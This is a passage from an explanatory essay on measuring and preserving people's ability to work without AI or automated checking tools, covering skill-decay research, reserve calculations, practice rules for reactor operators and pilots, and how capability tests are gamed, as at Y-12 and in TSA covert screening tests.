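US defense procurement applies the same idea to judgment rather than production. US law has long required an independent estimate of a major weapons program's full life-cycle cost before the program can go ahead. The Pentagon's Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation office prepares or reviews the estimate. The office doesn't run the program, so it has less reason than the program's managers to want a low figure. To produce its own estimate, it also needs people who can work out what a weapon should cost, rather than just read the contractor's figure.

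The two estimates are less independent than they look, because both usually start from a technical description that the program's managers supply. If that description understates the aircraft's weight or the amount of software, both estimates will probably be too low, and their agreement will be little evidence that either is right. The actual cost provides an outside check, but it is known only years later and reflects changes to the program that neither set of estimators could have foreseen.

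## How quickly does capability fade, and how often should it be tested?

An unaided score describes a team on the day of the test. If the software team's reviewers pass in January and the analysis service fails in September, the January score is useful only if the reviewers have kept most of their skill. That depends on how fast people and organizations forget and how much they practice in between.

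### How fast do people forget?

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 178 results from studies that trained adults in a task, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. It measured the change in standard deviations, so −1 means the average person scored one standard deviation lower than right after training.

| Time without practice | Average change | Results combined |
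|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | About 0 | 3 |
| 1 to 7 days | −1.01 | 89 |
| 8 to 14 days | −1.52 | 13 |
| 15 to 28 days | −0.93 | 19 |
| 29 to 90 days | −0.65 | 33 |
| 91 to 180 days | −1.39 | 7 |
| 181 to 365 days | −1.03 | 11 |
| More than 365 days | −1.27 | 3 |

People clearly lose skill, but the table does not give a usable forgetting curve. Each row combines different studies of different tasks, so the smaller loss after 29 to 90 days does not show that people regained skill. Half of the results come from gaps of a week or less, and only three from gaps of more than a year. The article's abstract gives the loss after a year as 1.4 standard deviations, slightly more than the table does. After a loss of that size, the average person would score lower than about 92 percent of people did originally. This does not mean that people keep 92 percent of their skill, although the article's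 discussion can be read that way.

Averaged over all intervals, people lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones (1.15 versus 0.75), and more when researchers scored accuracy than when they scored speed (1.00 versus 0.32). Checking code is a cognitive task that depends on accuracy, so skill at it probably fades faster than average. People also lost much more when the second test took place under different conditions from the first, though only four results support this. Conditions during an interruption are likely to differ from those in the training course. But 88 percent of the data came from laboratories, and the comparisons between kinds of task did not adjust for differences in the time between tests.

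A newer and much larger analysis covers long gaps better. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combined 1,344 results from 457 reports and found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. These figures apply only to skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), a dissertation on nearly the same data, defines procedural skill to exclude tasks in which people only recite or recognize the right answer, and most code review would fall outside that definition.

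Research closer to ordinary workplaces has found smaller losses. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average loss of 0.38 standard deviations across 111 results. The loss had no clear linear relationship to the length of the gap. Legoux, Gerein and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of emergency procedures that doctors had learned on simulators. According to the abstract in IVTeam's *Skill decline after CVC insertion simulation training*, scores had fallen significantly in all four studies that retested people after three months, but in only two of the five that waited a year or more. In most of the studies, people still did better than before they trained.

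Longer initial training may not keep skills from fading. A MITRE review of research on skill retention (2021) describes an experiment in which 465 students practiced a tracking task for one hour or eight. The longer practice helped at first, but after two years without practice both groups performed equally well. In another experiment, people with more training needed proportionately fewer trials to regain their old level. Former experts may therefore become useful again sooner than new recruits, even if both do badly on the first day.

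### How fast do organizations forget?

Economists and management scholars have estimated how much whole organizations forget by studying production costs. A factory usually needs fewer hours per unit as it gains experience. If that experience fades, a factory that slows down or stops should need more hours per unit when production picks up again.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, studied American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75 percent of its stock of experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped building would have about 3 percent left after a year (0.75¹²).

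Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, found much slower forgetting in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 airliner. He estimated that production workers retained about 96 percent of their experience each month, which leaves 61 percent after a year.

The shipyard figure is disputed. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, used better data on the same program and estimated that the yards lost only a few percent a month, much closer to Benkard's figure. Forgetting is hard to measure when yards and factories change what they build. If costs rise after a yard switches to a new type of ship, its workers may be learning a new job without having forgotten the old one. Benkard faced a similar problem because Lockheed introduced a new version of the L-1011, so he allowed for experience on one version being only partly useful on the other.

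These estimates measure labor costs, not the ability to work without an aid. They also combine several causes, since a factory can lose experience when its workers forget, when they leave, or when it breaks up a good production line. Combining them can help an organization plan its reserve, because an interruption would expose all of these losses together.

### A rule for keeping count

Shipyard researchers and Gan and Gan use the same basic rule:

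K_next = q × K_now + u

K_now is today's capability, q is the share of it that remains in the next period, and u is what practice and training add. Gan and Gan measure capability in units of d' squared and count only specialist skill. q falls when trained staff leave, and u rises when the organization hires experienced people. If checking requires several skills, each has its own q.

To keep its capability level, a team must gain as much from practice and training as it loses each period. That gain, u, must equal (1 − q) × K, where K is the team's capability and q is the share it retains from one period to the next. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization with the medium checker has a capability of 2.46 and a q of 0.85, so it would lose 0.37 in a period without practice or training.

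The rule assumes that people lose the same share in every period. If half of the gains remain after 6.5 months, as in the 2025 analysis of accuracy, q is about 0.90 a month (0.5 to the power 1/6.5). But that analysis fitted a straight line, under which all of the gains would be gone after 13 months, while a constant rate of loss would leave a quarter of them. In work for the Australian army, DSTO's *Skill Acquisition and Retention in Training* found that the way a model represents learning and forgetting greatly influences its results.

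### How to estimate the surviving share

The simplest way to estimate q is to test people, leave them without practice for one period, and test them again. If their capability falls from 2.46 to 2.09, q is 2.09/2.46, or about 0.85.

Few organizations can stop everyone from practicing, so Gan and Gan suggest using regression, a statistical method that separates the influence of several factors. The organization relates each person's new score to their previous score and to records of their practice and training between the tests. The coefficients on practice and training estimate how much each adds. The coefficient on the previous score estimates q if the tests are one period apart and q⁴ if they are four periods apart. With four periods between tests, a coefficient of 0.656 therefore gives a q of about 0.90.

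Measurement error makes this estimate too low. Someone who got lucky on the first test will probably score lower on the second, which looks like forgetting, and someone who was unlucky will seem to improve. Both effects weaken the link between the two scores. In the simplest case, the regression gives

estimated q = true q × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of people's real differences in capability and E is the variance of the measurement error. Suppose that the true q is 0.9 and that V and E are equal. The regression will give 0.45, and the organization will think that its people forget more than half of their skill every period.

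Gan and Gan's remedy is to split the first test into two halves and score them separately. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so differences that appear in both are probably real. An instrumental-variable estimate then divides how closely one half predicts the next test by how closely it predicts the other half. In the example, both figures are equally free of luck, and the estimate is 0.9.

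Splitting the test doesn't remove every bias. A reviewer who was ill on the day did badly on both halves. If managers send their weakest reviewers for training, training may look useless or even harmful. Repeated tests also give people practice, which can make skills seem to last longer than they would in normal work. According to an abstract posted by IFP (2024), a research digest at New York University, choices in measurement and analysis can bias estimates of decay, especially when people relearn the skill during testing.

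### How large must the reserve be?

The reserve is the capability an organization must have when an interruption begins to keep meeting the standard until help arrives. The calculation uses the required capability K\*, the surviving share q, and the number of periods L before new training takes effect.

Suppose that L is 4, so that training started on the first day of the interruption begins to help four periods later. Until then, the organization has to make four periods' decisions with the skill it already has. Capability at the start is K₀. By the fourth of those periods it has faded three times and is q³ × K₀. This is the lowest point, so if the organization meets the standard then, it has met it throughout. In general,

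K₀ ≥ K\* / q^(L − 1)

If q is 0.9, a team that starts with exactly the required capability has 0.9, 0.81 and then 0.729 of it in the next three periods. To still have enough in the fourth period, it must start with 1 / 0.729 = 1.372 times the requirement.

The standard from the earlier example, finding 90 percent of faults at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, requires a capability of 8.31. A team that starts at that level would find about 81 percent by the fourth period. To still find 90 percent by then, it needs to start at 8.31 × 1.372 = 11.4, enough to find about 96 percent when the interruption begins. A team that only just passes its unaided test would therefore fall below the standard during a long interruption.

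The reserve grows quickly when skills fade fast or training takes long:

| Share surviving each period | L = 2 | L = 4 | L = 8 | L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.37 | 2.09 | 3.19 |
| 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.95 | 4.77 | 11.64 |

This is why the dispute over shipyards matters. If L is four months, the reserve must be 2.37 times the requirement under the estimate of 75 percent a month, but only 1.13 times under Benkard's 96 percent. An organization that didn't remove measurement error from its estimate of q, and so used 0.45 instead of 0.9, would conclude that it needed 11 times the requirement and would probably give up.

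Several things can reduce the reserve a team needs. Checking by hand during the interruption is practice and may slow the loss of capability. Outside experts may arrive before the trainees are ready, or the aid may come back. If people already in training qualify in time for the third period and can meet 0.2 of the requirement, the team with a q of 0.9 can start with 1.125 times the requirement instead of 1.372.

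The organization can also accept more false alarms. If it lets reviewers wrongly reject 20 percent of sound changes during an interruption, finding 90 percent of faults requires a capability of 4.26, about half as much as before, and the reserve falls from 11.4 to 5.8. But the extra rejections cause delays, and someone has to deal with them.

### Why frequent small tests can't track decline

The earlier test, with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, is too imprecise for monthly checks on whether reviewers' scores are falling. Its standard error is about 0.8 in the square of d', and the difference between two such tests has a standard error of about 1.13 because both contain error. A team whose squared d' had really fallen by 0.37 would score higher on the second test more than a third of the time.

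Each test would need roughly 3,700 faulty and 3,700 sound cases for a loss of 0.37 to equal two standard errors. At an hour and a half per change, as in the invented exercise, one test would take about 11,000 hours, or six years of one person's work. Even then, if the true loss were exactly 0.37, about half of such comparisons would show a smaller loss and fall short of two standard errors.

Waiting longer makes the loss larger and therefore easier to see. The table uses a q of 0.85 and assumes no practice or training between the tests.

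| Periods between tests | Capability lost | Faulty cases needed in each test (and as many sound ones) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 3,700 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 270 |
| 10 | 1.98 | 130 |

Tests five periods apart need far fewer cases than tests one period apart, but only because more skill has been lost by then, which makes the decline easier to detect. The team has lost 56 percent of its specialist skill after five periods and 80 percent after ten, so the warning comes late.

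Combining results from many people avoids the wait. If 37 reviewers each judge 100 faulty and 100 sound cases, they produce 3,700 verdicts on faulty cases and 3,700 on sound ones. This is feasible for a large company but not for a team of ten. The reviewers should get different cases, because if they all judge the same ones, a few unusually hard cases will affect everyone's score. The same people should take both tests. The result is still an average, so it will not identify a single reviewer who has declined badly.

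### Choosing an interval

Showing that a team is far below a standard takes many fewer cases than measuring a small decline. An organization can therefore run small tests against the standard fairly often and estimate q only occasionally, by pooling everyone's results.

The reserve formula also helps to set the gap between tests. An interruption might begin just before the next test is due, when skill has been fading since the last one. If tests are T periods apart and nobody practices in between, the score on each test has to be at least

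K\* / q^(T + L − 1)

With q = 0.9 and L = 4, a team tested every four periods needs 2.09 times the requirement on test day, while a team tested every period needs 1.52 times. If regular practice keeps skill from fading between tests, 1.37 times is enough. Practice can therefore replace some of the testing, but only if somebody checks that people do it.

### Practice floors for reactor operators and pilots

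A practice floor sets a minimum amount of recent hands-on work. Gan and Gan describe two examples from US regulations.

A licensed nuclear reactor operator must actually perform the operator's functions for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. That comes to 56 or 60 hours, a little over a tenth of a full-time job. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to duty. All licensed operators must also pass an operating test every year and practice specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

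An airline pilot may not work a flight without having made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days. Three short flights can meet this requirement, even if the autopilot does nearly everything between takeoff and landing. The simulator studies discussed earlier suggest that pilots are more likely to lose the ability to keep track of a situation and diagnose a failure. Three landings in good weather give them little practice at either.

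Gan and Gan suggest that other organizations copy the three parts of the reactor rules: a minimum volume of unaided work, a periodic unaided test, and a supervised return for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would base the minimum on the required capability rather than on hours. For example, under the accounting rule, a team that has to hold a capability of 11.4 with a q of 0.9 loses 1.14 each period. If the team finds from its records that ten unaided reviews add 0.2 (an invented figure), it needs about 57 reviews per period, or fewer if training supplies part of the gain. The real number of reviews would probably be higher, since the team is likely to learn less from the fiftieth review than from the fifth.

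Minimums based on hours or landings are easier to enforce because an inspector can count them. But 60 hours of quiet shifts give an operator little practice with emergencies, which is presumably why the reactor rules also require simulated events and a test.

### Manual flying in the United States

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told airlines that manual handling errors had increased and encouraged them to include more manual flying in training and routine flights. It said that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. A working group of government and industry made a similar recommendation later that year.

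In January 2016, three years after the FAA began encouraging pilots to practice manual flight, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General, who audits the FAA, reported on the results. According to Gan and Gan, the audit found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also not in a good position to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were practicing more.

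The FAA has since strengthened the training. In 2017 it replaced its 2013 alert with a new one, which encouraged airlines to adopt policies for developing and maintaining manual flying skills. Since March 2019, airlines have had to give pilots simulator training in manually flown slow flight, stalls, recovery from unusual attitudes and flight with unreliable airspeed readings. In November 2022, the FAA published broader guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path, which also covers manual flying.

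The simulator requirement is the most important of these changes because it makes airlines train pilots for situations that rarely occur on ordinary flights. The alert and the guidance are advice, and neither sets a minimum amount of manual flying between training sessions. The gap that the auditor found in 2016 could therefore remain at any airline that does not keep its own records.

### Keeping submarine designers in practice

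Training replacements for some skills takes so long that no reserve could cover the gap. RAND, an American research organization, has studied this problem in submarine design, which a country may need to do only once in a generation.

In *Australia's Submarine Design Capabilities and Capacities* (2011), RAND estimated that Australia would need about 1,000 skilled designers and engineers in industry and government to create and oversee a new conventional submarine design. Australia lacked this workforce, and RAND thought that building it at home would take 15 to 20 years, or less with experienced people from abroad. If 90 percent of the skill survived each year and replacements took 15 years, the reserve formula would require starting with more than four times the capability needed, which no government would pay to keep idle.

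The alternative is to keep a smaller group at work. *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (RAND, 2007) examined a coming gap between the design of one class of American submarine and the next. It advised the Navy either to start the next design early and spread it over more years, or to employ more designers than current work required. Both options rely on continued practice rather than on skills that fade when unused. Spreading out the work lets people practice on a real submarine design, but a slower project can cost more, and its early decisions may be out of date by the time the boat is built.

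Britain's Astute submarine program supports the concern. It began after a long gap in design work, ran years late, and needed help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The program had other problems too, so the delay doesn't measure how much design skill Britain had lost. But Britain could get this help only because an ally still had practicing designers and was willing to lend them.

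## How can these measures mislead or be gamed?

The calculations so far assume each score is accurate. But a score can be too high because people knew about the test in advance or had hidden help. It can also be too low because they didn't try or struggled to use the old tools.

### Announced and surprise tests

An announced test lets people prepare and lets managers choose who takes it. Suppose three of the software team's ten reviewers find 90 percent of faults unaided, and the other seven find 60 percent. The average for all ten is 69 percent. If the manager sends only the best three to the test, the result is 90 percent, even though every answer is genuine.

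In June 2003, Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, held a mock attack that was supposed to supply realistic data for its security plan. Shortly beforehand, two guards saw computer simulations of all four planned scenarios, according to *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), a report by the US Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General. *Guards Cheated Nuke Security Drills* (2004) quotes the office's verdict that the test was "tainted and unreliable", and its finding that managers had replaced other guards with the best-prepared ones. According to POGO's *Cheating on Security Tests at Y-12 Is Nothing New*, guards told the inspectors that in earlier years they had known which building and wall the attackers would target.

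Surprise tests avoid this only if they stay secret. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) runs tests in which undercover testers try to carry weapons or dummy bombs past airport screeners. In fiscal year 2015, a contractor repeated the tests that local TSA staff had been running at 40 airports. GAO's *Aviation Security*, published in 2016, reports that screeners did worse when the contractor ran the tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted had trouble finding testers who could stay anonymous.

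TSA then set up its own headquarters team to check the local results. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analyzed about 15,600 tests over three six-month periods. In each period, checkpoint screeners caught less when headquarters ran the test than when their own airport did, and the gap exceeded TSA's limit. For checked baggage, the gap stayed within the limit. The detection rates are classified, but GAO's auditors saw some likely causes of the checkpoint gap. At one airport, the official in charge of the tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognized a test because the airport always used the same bag. About 80 local teams also assembled their own test bags, so part of the gap may come from easier bags.

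Secrecy can also conflict with safety. A real security breach at San Francisco's airport in February 2003 emptied its largest terminal and affected more than 40 flights, at an estimated cost of $800,000. Managers then had the camera room follow testers so that staff could contain any new breach quickly. According to the Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), the camera room also sent testers' descriptions and locations to the checkpoints between August 2003 and May 2004. TSA managers at the airport denied ordering this, but the screening contractor's staff said one of them had. The practice ended after an employee refused to take part.

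Warnings about covert tests can spread well beyond one airport. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) describes a 2006 email to about 388 TSA staff that gave details of a tester's appearance and methods. A senior official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people read it. TSA denied that the email had compromised the tests and said that airport police had spread the warning first. The Inspector General's office replied that nobody had told its testers about the warning, so they could not change their methods for the 11 airports still on their list.

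TSA's inspection office now notifies an airport's security director of a test only just before it starts, tests several checkpoints at once, and leaves after the first round because word spreads.

Making an inspection a surprise doesn't always change its result. Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 Danish public hospitals to announced or unannounced inspections. Every hospital received a date, but inspectors visited 12 about three months early. They found shortcomings in 4.0 percent of their ratings at those 12 and 3.5 percent at the others, a difference that could easily be chance. But the 95 percent interval includes increases of up to 2.5 percentage points at the hospitals visited early, which would be large compared with 3.5 percent.

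The Danish results also did not affect accreditation and were not published, so managers had little reason to prepare. Advance notice probably matters most where a good result is valuable and a few days of preparation can produce one.

For the software team, a reasonable compromise is to announce that a test will happen during the quarter, keep the date and cases secret, and draw names at random from the people on duty. Someone who isn't taking the test should be able to stop it if real work is at risk. Fully announced tests are still useful as a first step, because a team that fails with three weeks' warning is unlikely to pass without it.

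### Unfamiliar tools and low effort

Reviewers in an unaided test may have to use log-search tools they last used two years ago. Their scores then depend partly on how quickly they find the right menu. A warm-up and a second attempt can help separate unfamiliarity with the tools from lost skill.

Suppose reviewers found 80 percent of faults before the analysis service arrived and now find 55 percent on their first unaided attempt. If they find 77 percent in a new, equally difficult set of cases after an hour's practice with the old tools, most of the apparent loss was due to unfamiliarity. The first score is still worth reporting because it better predicts how reviewers would perform on the first morning of an interruption. Reviewers who use the old tools every day should also take both sets of cases, to show how much scores rise just from having seen the format before.

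TSA introduced something similar in 2015, when it allowed screeners up to two practice runs before the scored attempt in the hands-on parts of their annual test. Screeners had complained that the old format made them anxious. GAO reports that pass rates rose and that TSA officials credited the changes to the test. But TSA had also spread the test over the year and moved parts of it to a more realistic setting, so the effect of the practice runs alone is unknown.

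Marking can change as well. Pass rates on the same test dipped in 2010, and officials attributed this to stricter marking after TSA's own staff took over from a contractor. If the old and new markers had scored the same sample, TSA could have measured how much of the dip came from the change in marking.

Low effort is harder to identify. TSA's testers assign each failed covert test to one of three causes: the screener didn't know what to do, did the task incorrectly, or didn't treat it as important enough. The last cause is the closest to low effort, but GAO found that some testers may not be choosing the right cause.

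The software team could include a few obvious faults and record how long each decision takes. A reviewer who misses the obvious faults and approves an hour's work in two minutes probably isn't trying. The team could then offer a small bonus for correct verdicts on a second attempt. If the score jumps, lack of effort was probably the problem, though a bonus also gives people a reason to cheat.

### Concealed AI use

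Suppose reviewers find 60 percent of faults unaided and 90 percent with an AI assistant. If a third of them secretly use one during the test, the team will score 70 percent instead of 60. Some may use AI without realizing it, because search engines and code editors can have it built in. Testers should therefore supply computers with these features switched off instead of relying on reviewers' promises not to use AI.

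| Precaution | What it can exclude | What it can't exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking AI services on the company network | Access through that network | Phones, home computers and AI models installed on a laptop |
| A supervised room with prepared computers and no phones | Nearly all outside help during the session | Leaked cases and notes written with AI beforehand |
| Asking people to explain their verdicts afterward | Answers that they don't understand | AI answers that they do understand |

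Testing people in a supervised room is practical for an afternoon but not for a six-week exercise. It can also make scores too low if people lose access to colleagues and reference material they would have in a real interruption. The team could instead let everyone do a longer piece of work unsupervised, then give a few people, chosen at random, a short supervised test on similar cases. A large difference between the two results would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't prove cheating, because some people do badly when watched.

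Supervising a test can't help if the answers leak first. After a security breach at Y-12 in July 2012, the Department of Energy ordered an inspection that included a test of the guards' knowledge. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012) investigated what happened to the test. According to *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*, the government emailed it to the site's main contractor, which forwarded it to a manager at the guards' employer. It reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". They said they hadn't noticed the heading, which identified it as a test key. The investigators suspected that someone had meant to cheat but couldn't prove it. The email hadn't told the recipient to keep the test secret.

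The simplest remedy is to keep the cases away from everyone in the organization being tested. Using several versions limits the damage if one leaks.

### When the score becomes a target

People train for what a test measures. After reviewing screeners' 2013 results in pat-downs, bag searches and the screening of people with disabilities, TSA added training to address the weaknesses. This is sensible, but a weakness that no test covers may get no extra training.

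The choice of tests therefore matters. GAO found that the TSA office responsible for the airport-run tests chose scenarios mainly by judging which procedures screeners often got wrong. It didn't use the agency's formal assessments of the most likely threats. Screeners could have improved at the tested procedures without getting better at stopping the most likely attacks. Airline pilots' regular checks have a related problem. They use fairly predictable scenarios, and skills learned that way may not transfer to surprises.

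Planted errors can narrow training in the same way. Suppose the software team plants only access-control faults and rewards reviewers for finding them. After a year, reviewers find 90 percent of these faults, up from 70, but they pay less attention to timing faults and find only 50 percent of those, down from 70. If the two kinds are equally common, reviewers still find 70 percent of faults overall, although the official score has risen by 20 points.

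To prevent this, the team should plant several kinds of fault, chosen from past incidents and from those it judges could do the most harm, and keep at least one kind out of the training material. It should also replace cases that people have learned to recognize. TSA may replace a planted X-ray image that nearly everyone spots with a harder one, and it reviews images that nearly everyone misses in case they are unrealistically difficult. Keeping a small secret set of cases unchanged makes scores comparable across years, as long as reviewers don't learn the answers afterward.

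A flattering score can also become the official one. Each quarter, TSA reported detection rates from airport-run tests to the White House budget office as a performance measure, even though its headquarters team was getting lower rates at checkpoints. In October 2018, TSA told the budget office that it was reassessing the quality of these results. Good Morning America recalls a 2015 ABC News report that screening had failed to stop test teams from the Department of Homeland Security 95 percent of the time. Those teams tested equipment and procedures as well as screeners, so their results don't measure screeners' skill alone.

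### Surveys and self-reports

Asking people about skill loss is much cheaper than testing for it. The management consultancy Boston Consulting Group surveyed 70 senior executives in several industries in June 2026. Half said they were already seeing deskilling in their organizations, and more than 60 percent expected it to become a material threat within three to five years.

These figures measure executives' opinions. BCG reports no tests of employees' unaided work and doesn't explain how it chose the executives, so half of this group may not represent half of all companies. An executive who sees a weak analysis can't easily tell whether its writer has lost a skill, never had it or was in a hurry. Executives may also miss a real loss of skill when results are good. The developers in METR's study badly misjudged how AI affected even their own speed, and judging other people's abilities is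 probably no easier.

BCG also has a commercial interest, because it sells advice to companies and follows its findings with six recommended strategies. This is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the findings false.

In a survey by General Assembly, which sells training, 52 percent of 510 human-resources and training leaders said that AI was degrading skills such as communication, conflict resolution and collaboration (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI training may be weakening workers' human skills*). BCG's executives, by contrast, saw judgment and decision-making as most at risk, and considered skills that depend on human relationships, such as empathy and listening, relatively safe. A company that chose what to test from one of these surveys could easily overlook skills that respondents to the other considered urgent.

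Self-reports are more useful when they ask about events, because someone can check the answers against records. For example, "When did you last review a change without the analysis service?" is a better question than "Have your skills declined?" The team can also test a random sample of respondents. If those who say they are confident score no better than the rest, reported confidence is a poor substitute for a test.

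The News International's *Is AI deskilling you?* reports that BCG's David Martin suggested workers take a week off from AI every quarter to prove that they can manage without it. That week would produce only another self-report unless someone else marked the work.

### Composite scores

A company may want to combine its results into a single "dependency score". In this invented example, each function gets a mark out of 100 for how well staff perform it without AI, so a higher score means less dependence. The company considers 50 the lowest acceptable mark for each function.

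| Function | Minimum | Last year | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write sound changes | 50 | 60 | 90 |
| Find faults in changes | 50 | 65 | 90 |
| Diagnose a failure | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Restore lost data | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **60** | **65** |

The average has risen by five points, but the only person who could restore lost data has left. After a serious failure, the company could diagnose the problem and write a fix, but its customers' records would still be missing. Giving data recovery twice the weight of the other functions would lower this year's score to 52, still above 50.

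Averaging scores across functions can mislead when every function is essential, because a high score for writing changes can offset a zero for data recovery. A separate minimum for each function prevents this. Averages are suitable when functions can make up for each other, as when two teams can share the same reviews.

The company should also treat a missing result as a gap. GAO found that in fiscal year 2013, nearly 14 percent of US airports submitted no results from planted X-ray images to TSA's national database. TSA blamed problems such as software on new machines and older machines that couldn't upload results automatically. Whatever the reason, an average of the submitted results leaves those airports out.

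Setting a separate minimum for each function produces more false alarms. If a company tests 20 adequate functions and each has an independent 5 percent chance of failing through bad luck, the chance that at least one fails is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). The company should therefore set minimums only for essential functions and repeat a failed test before making expensive changes.

### Incentives and fairness

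A manager whose bonus depends on how many employees use AI has little reason to look for skills that AI use has weakened. BCG warns companies against rewarding AI use for its own sake. Neither a manager with that incentive nor the tool's supplier should choose the date, cases or people for an unaided test. On the other hand, reviewers who dislike the tool or want more colleagues may benefit from a low score.

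Since fiscal year 2018, TSA has tried to reward accurate testing by judging airport security directors partly on whether their local detection rates come close to the headquarters team's. A director can't meet this target just by making the local tests easier. Warning staff about the headquarters tests could still close the gap, so those tests also need to be kept secret.

Senior leaders may also ignore an accurate result. Starting in 2015, TSA's inspectors submitted nine security weaknesses to a new process for fixing them. By September 2018, the agency had formally resolved none of them through that process. In 2026, CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported that TSA had gone five months without responding to a watchdog's findings of serious weaknesses in airport screening. An organization should decide before a test who must act on the result and by when.

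Staff have reason to worry about being tested, and harsh consequences for failing strengthen the motive to cheat. By law, US airport screeners who fail a covert test must leave that duty at once and retrain before returning. Those who repeatedly fail part of the annual test can lose their jobs. Such strict rules are easier to defend for people who look for bombs than for office workers whose employer told them to use AI and gave them no time to practice without it.

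New evaluations can affect results even without the threat of dismissal. BCG reports that when the software company Salesforce introduced new evaluation methods alongside new technology, employees became anxious and performed worse. The company instead kept its usual review schedule and changed what it rewarded.

The software team could keep its test results out of decisions about individuals. An outside tester would show each person only their own score and give managers only the team's result. With ten reviewers, managers might still guess who did badly, so the company should also promise in writing not to use the scores for pay or dismissal. Paid time for the test would help, because people with nothing at stake may not try very hard.

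The promise needs one exception, which staff should know about beforehand. If a test shows that a reviewer's unaided work could endanger others, the tester has to tell someone who can take the reviewer off that task until they have practiced and passed a second test.

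## How much unaided capability is worth keeping?

A sound test may show that the software team could not manage without its analysis service. The team would still have to decide whether to do anything about it, because keeping people able to work unaided costs money and slows the work.

### The case against broad independence

Specialization always creates dependence. The software team didn't write its own operating system or programming language, and it couldn't maintain either if the suppliers disappeared. Few people would call this a failure. A team that mastered everything it relied on would have no time left for its own product, and reviewers who practice without a tool can't use that time to learn what the tool can't do. The practice would also protect the team only against losing that one tool.

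Practice costs output too. Singh and colleagues build this cost into their model of a firm that chooses how much of the work to route through a worker and how much to leave to AI. While the AI works, output is

α + δh(s − α)

where α is the share of a standard workload that the AI completes correctly alone, s is the share that the worker completes unaided, h is the worker's engagement from 0 to 1, and δ is how strongly that engagement affects the result. If the worker is less productive than the AI, any engagement lowers output. But it also affects the worker's skill in the next period, which is

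s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where π is the chance that the AI fails, φ is the rate of learning and γ is the rate at which skill erodes.

The table applies these formulas to an invented worker who can do 60 percent of a standard load. The AI can do 90 percent but fails 10 percent of the time. The other values (δ = 0.5, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3) come from one of Singh and colleagues' examples.

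| Engagement | Output while the AI works | Worker's skill next period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Half | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Full | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Full engagement reduces output by 0.15 of a load when the AI works, which is nine-tenths of the time, so the average loss is 0.135. It also lets the worker do about 0.09 more of a load in the next period, but the firm needs this only when the AI fails, which is a tenth of the time, so the average gain is less than 0.01. A firm that looked one period ahead would choose full engagement only if work done during a failure were worth about 14 times as much as ordinary work. That may be true in a hospital, but it is unlikely in an office that writes product descriptions.

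Practice on live work can also do harm. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organization with the strong checker misses 0.7 percent of errors while the checker works and 78.5 percent when the checker first fails. If its staff did a tenth of the checking unaided and nothing checked their work afterwards, the organization would miss about 8.5 percent of errors overall, twelve times as many as before. Running the checker after the reviewers have recorded their verdicts would prevent most of these misses, but the organization would then pay for both checks.

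Other protections may cost less than maintaining human skill. Gan and Gan note that an organization may need little or no human reserve if it can use a second checking tool, safely delay the decision, suspend the service or get outside experts in time. If the organization with the strong checker kept the weak one as a backup, then by their formula it would find about 53 percent of errors when the strong checker failed, instead of 21.5 percent. This would require no additional human skill, but the backup would have to supply independent evidence.

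Stopping work can protect against even more, because a team that releases no changes releases no faulty ones, including those whose faults its best reviewer would never recognize. Gan and Gan say that their model gives no general reason to maximize the share of work that people do.

### The case for keeping it

These alternatives have to be available when the main tool fails. If the analysis service doesn't cover new code, the backup may not cover it either, and one network failure can stop both. A hospital can't postpone emergency surgery. A software team can stop releasing changes, but then it also stops releasing security fixes.

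Backups and shutdowns also help only after somebody notices the failure. To catch a silent failure by testing the tool on fresh cases, a team needs people who can work out the right answers without it. The other protections therefore depend partly on people keeping some ability to check the work themselves. Gan and Gan point out that practiced staff might also shorten interruptions by restoring or replacing a failed checker sooner, a benefit their simulation leaves out.

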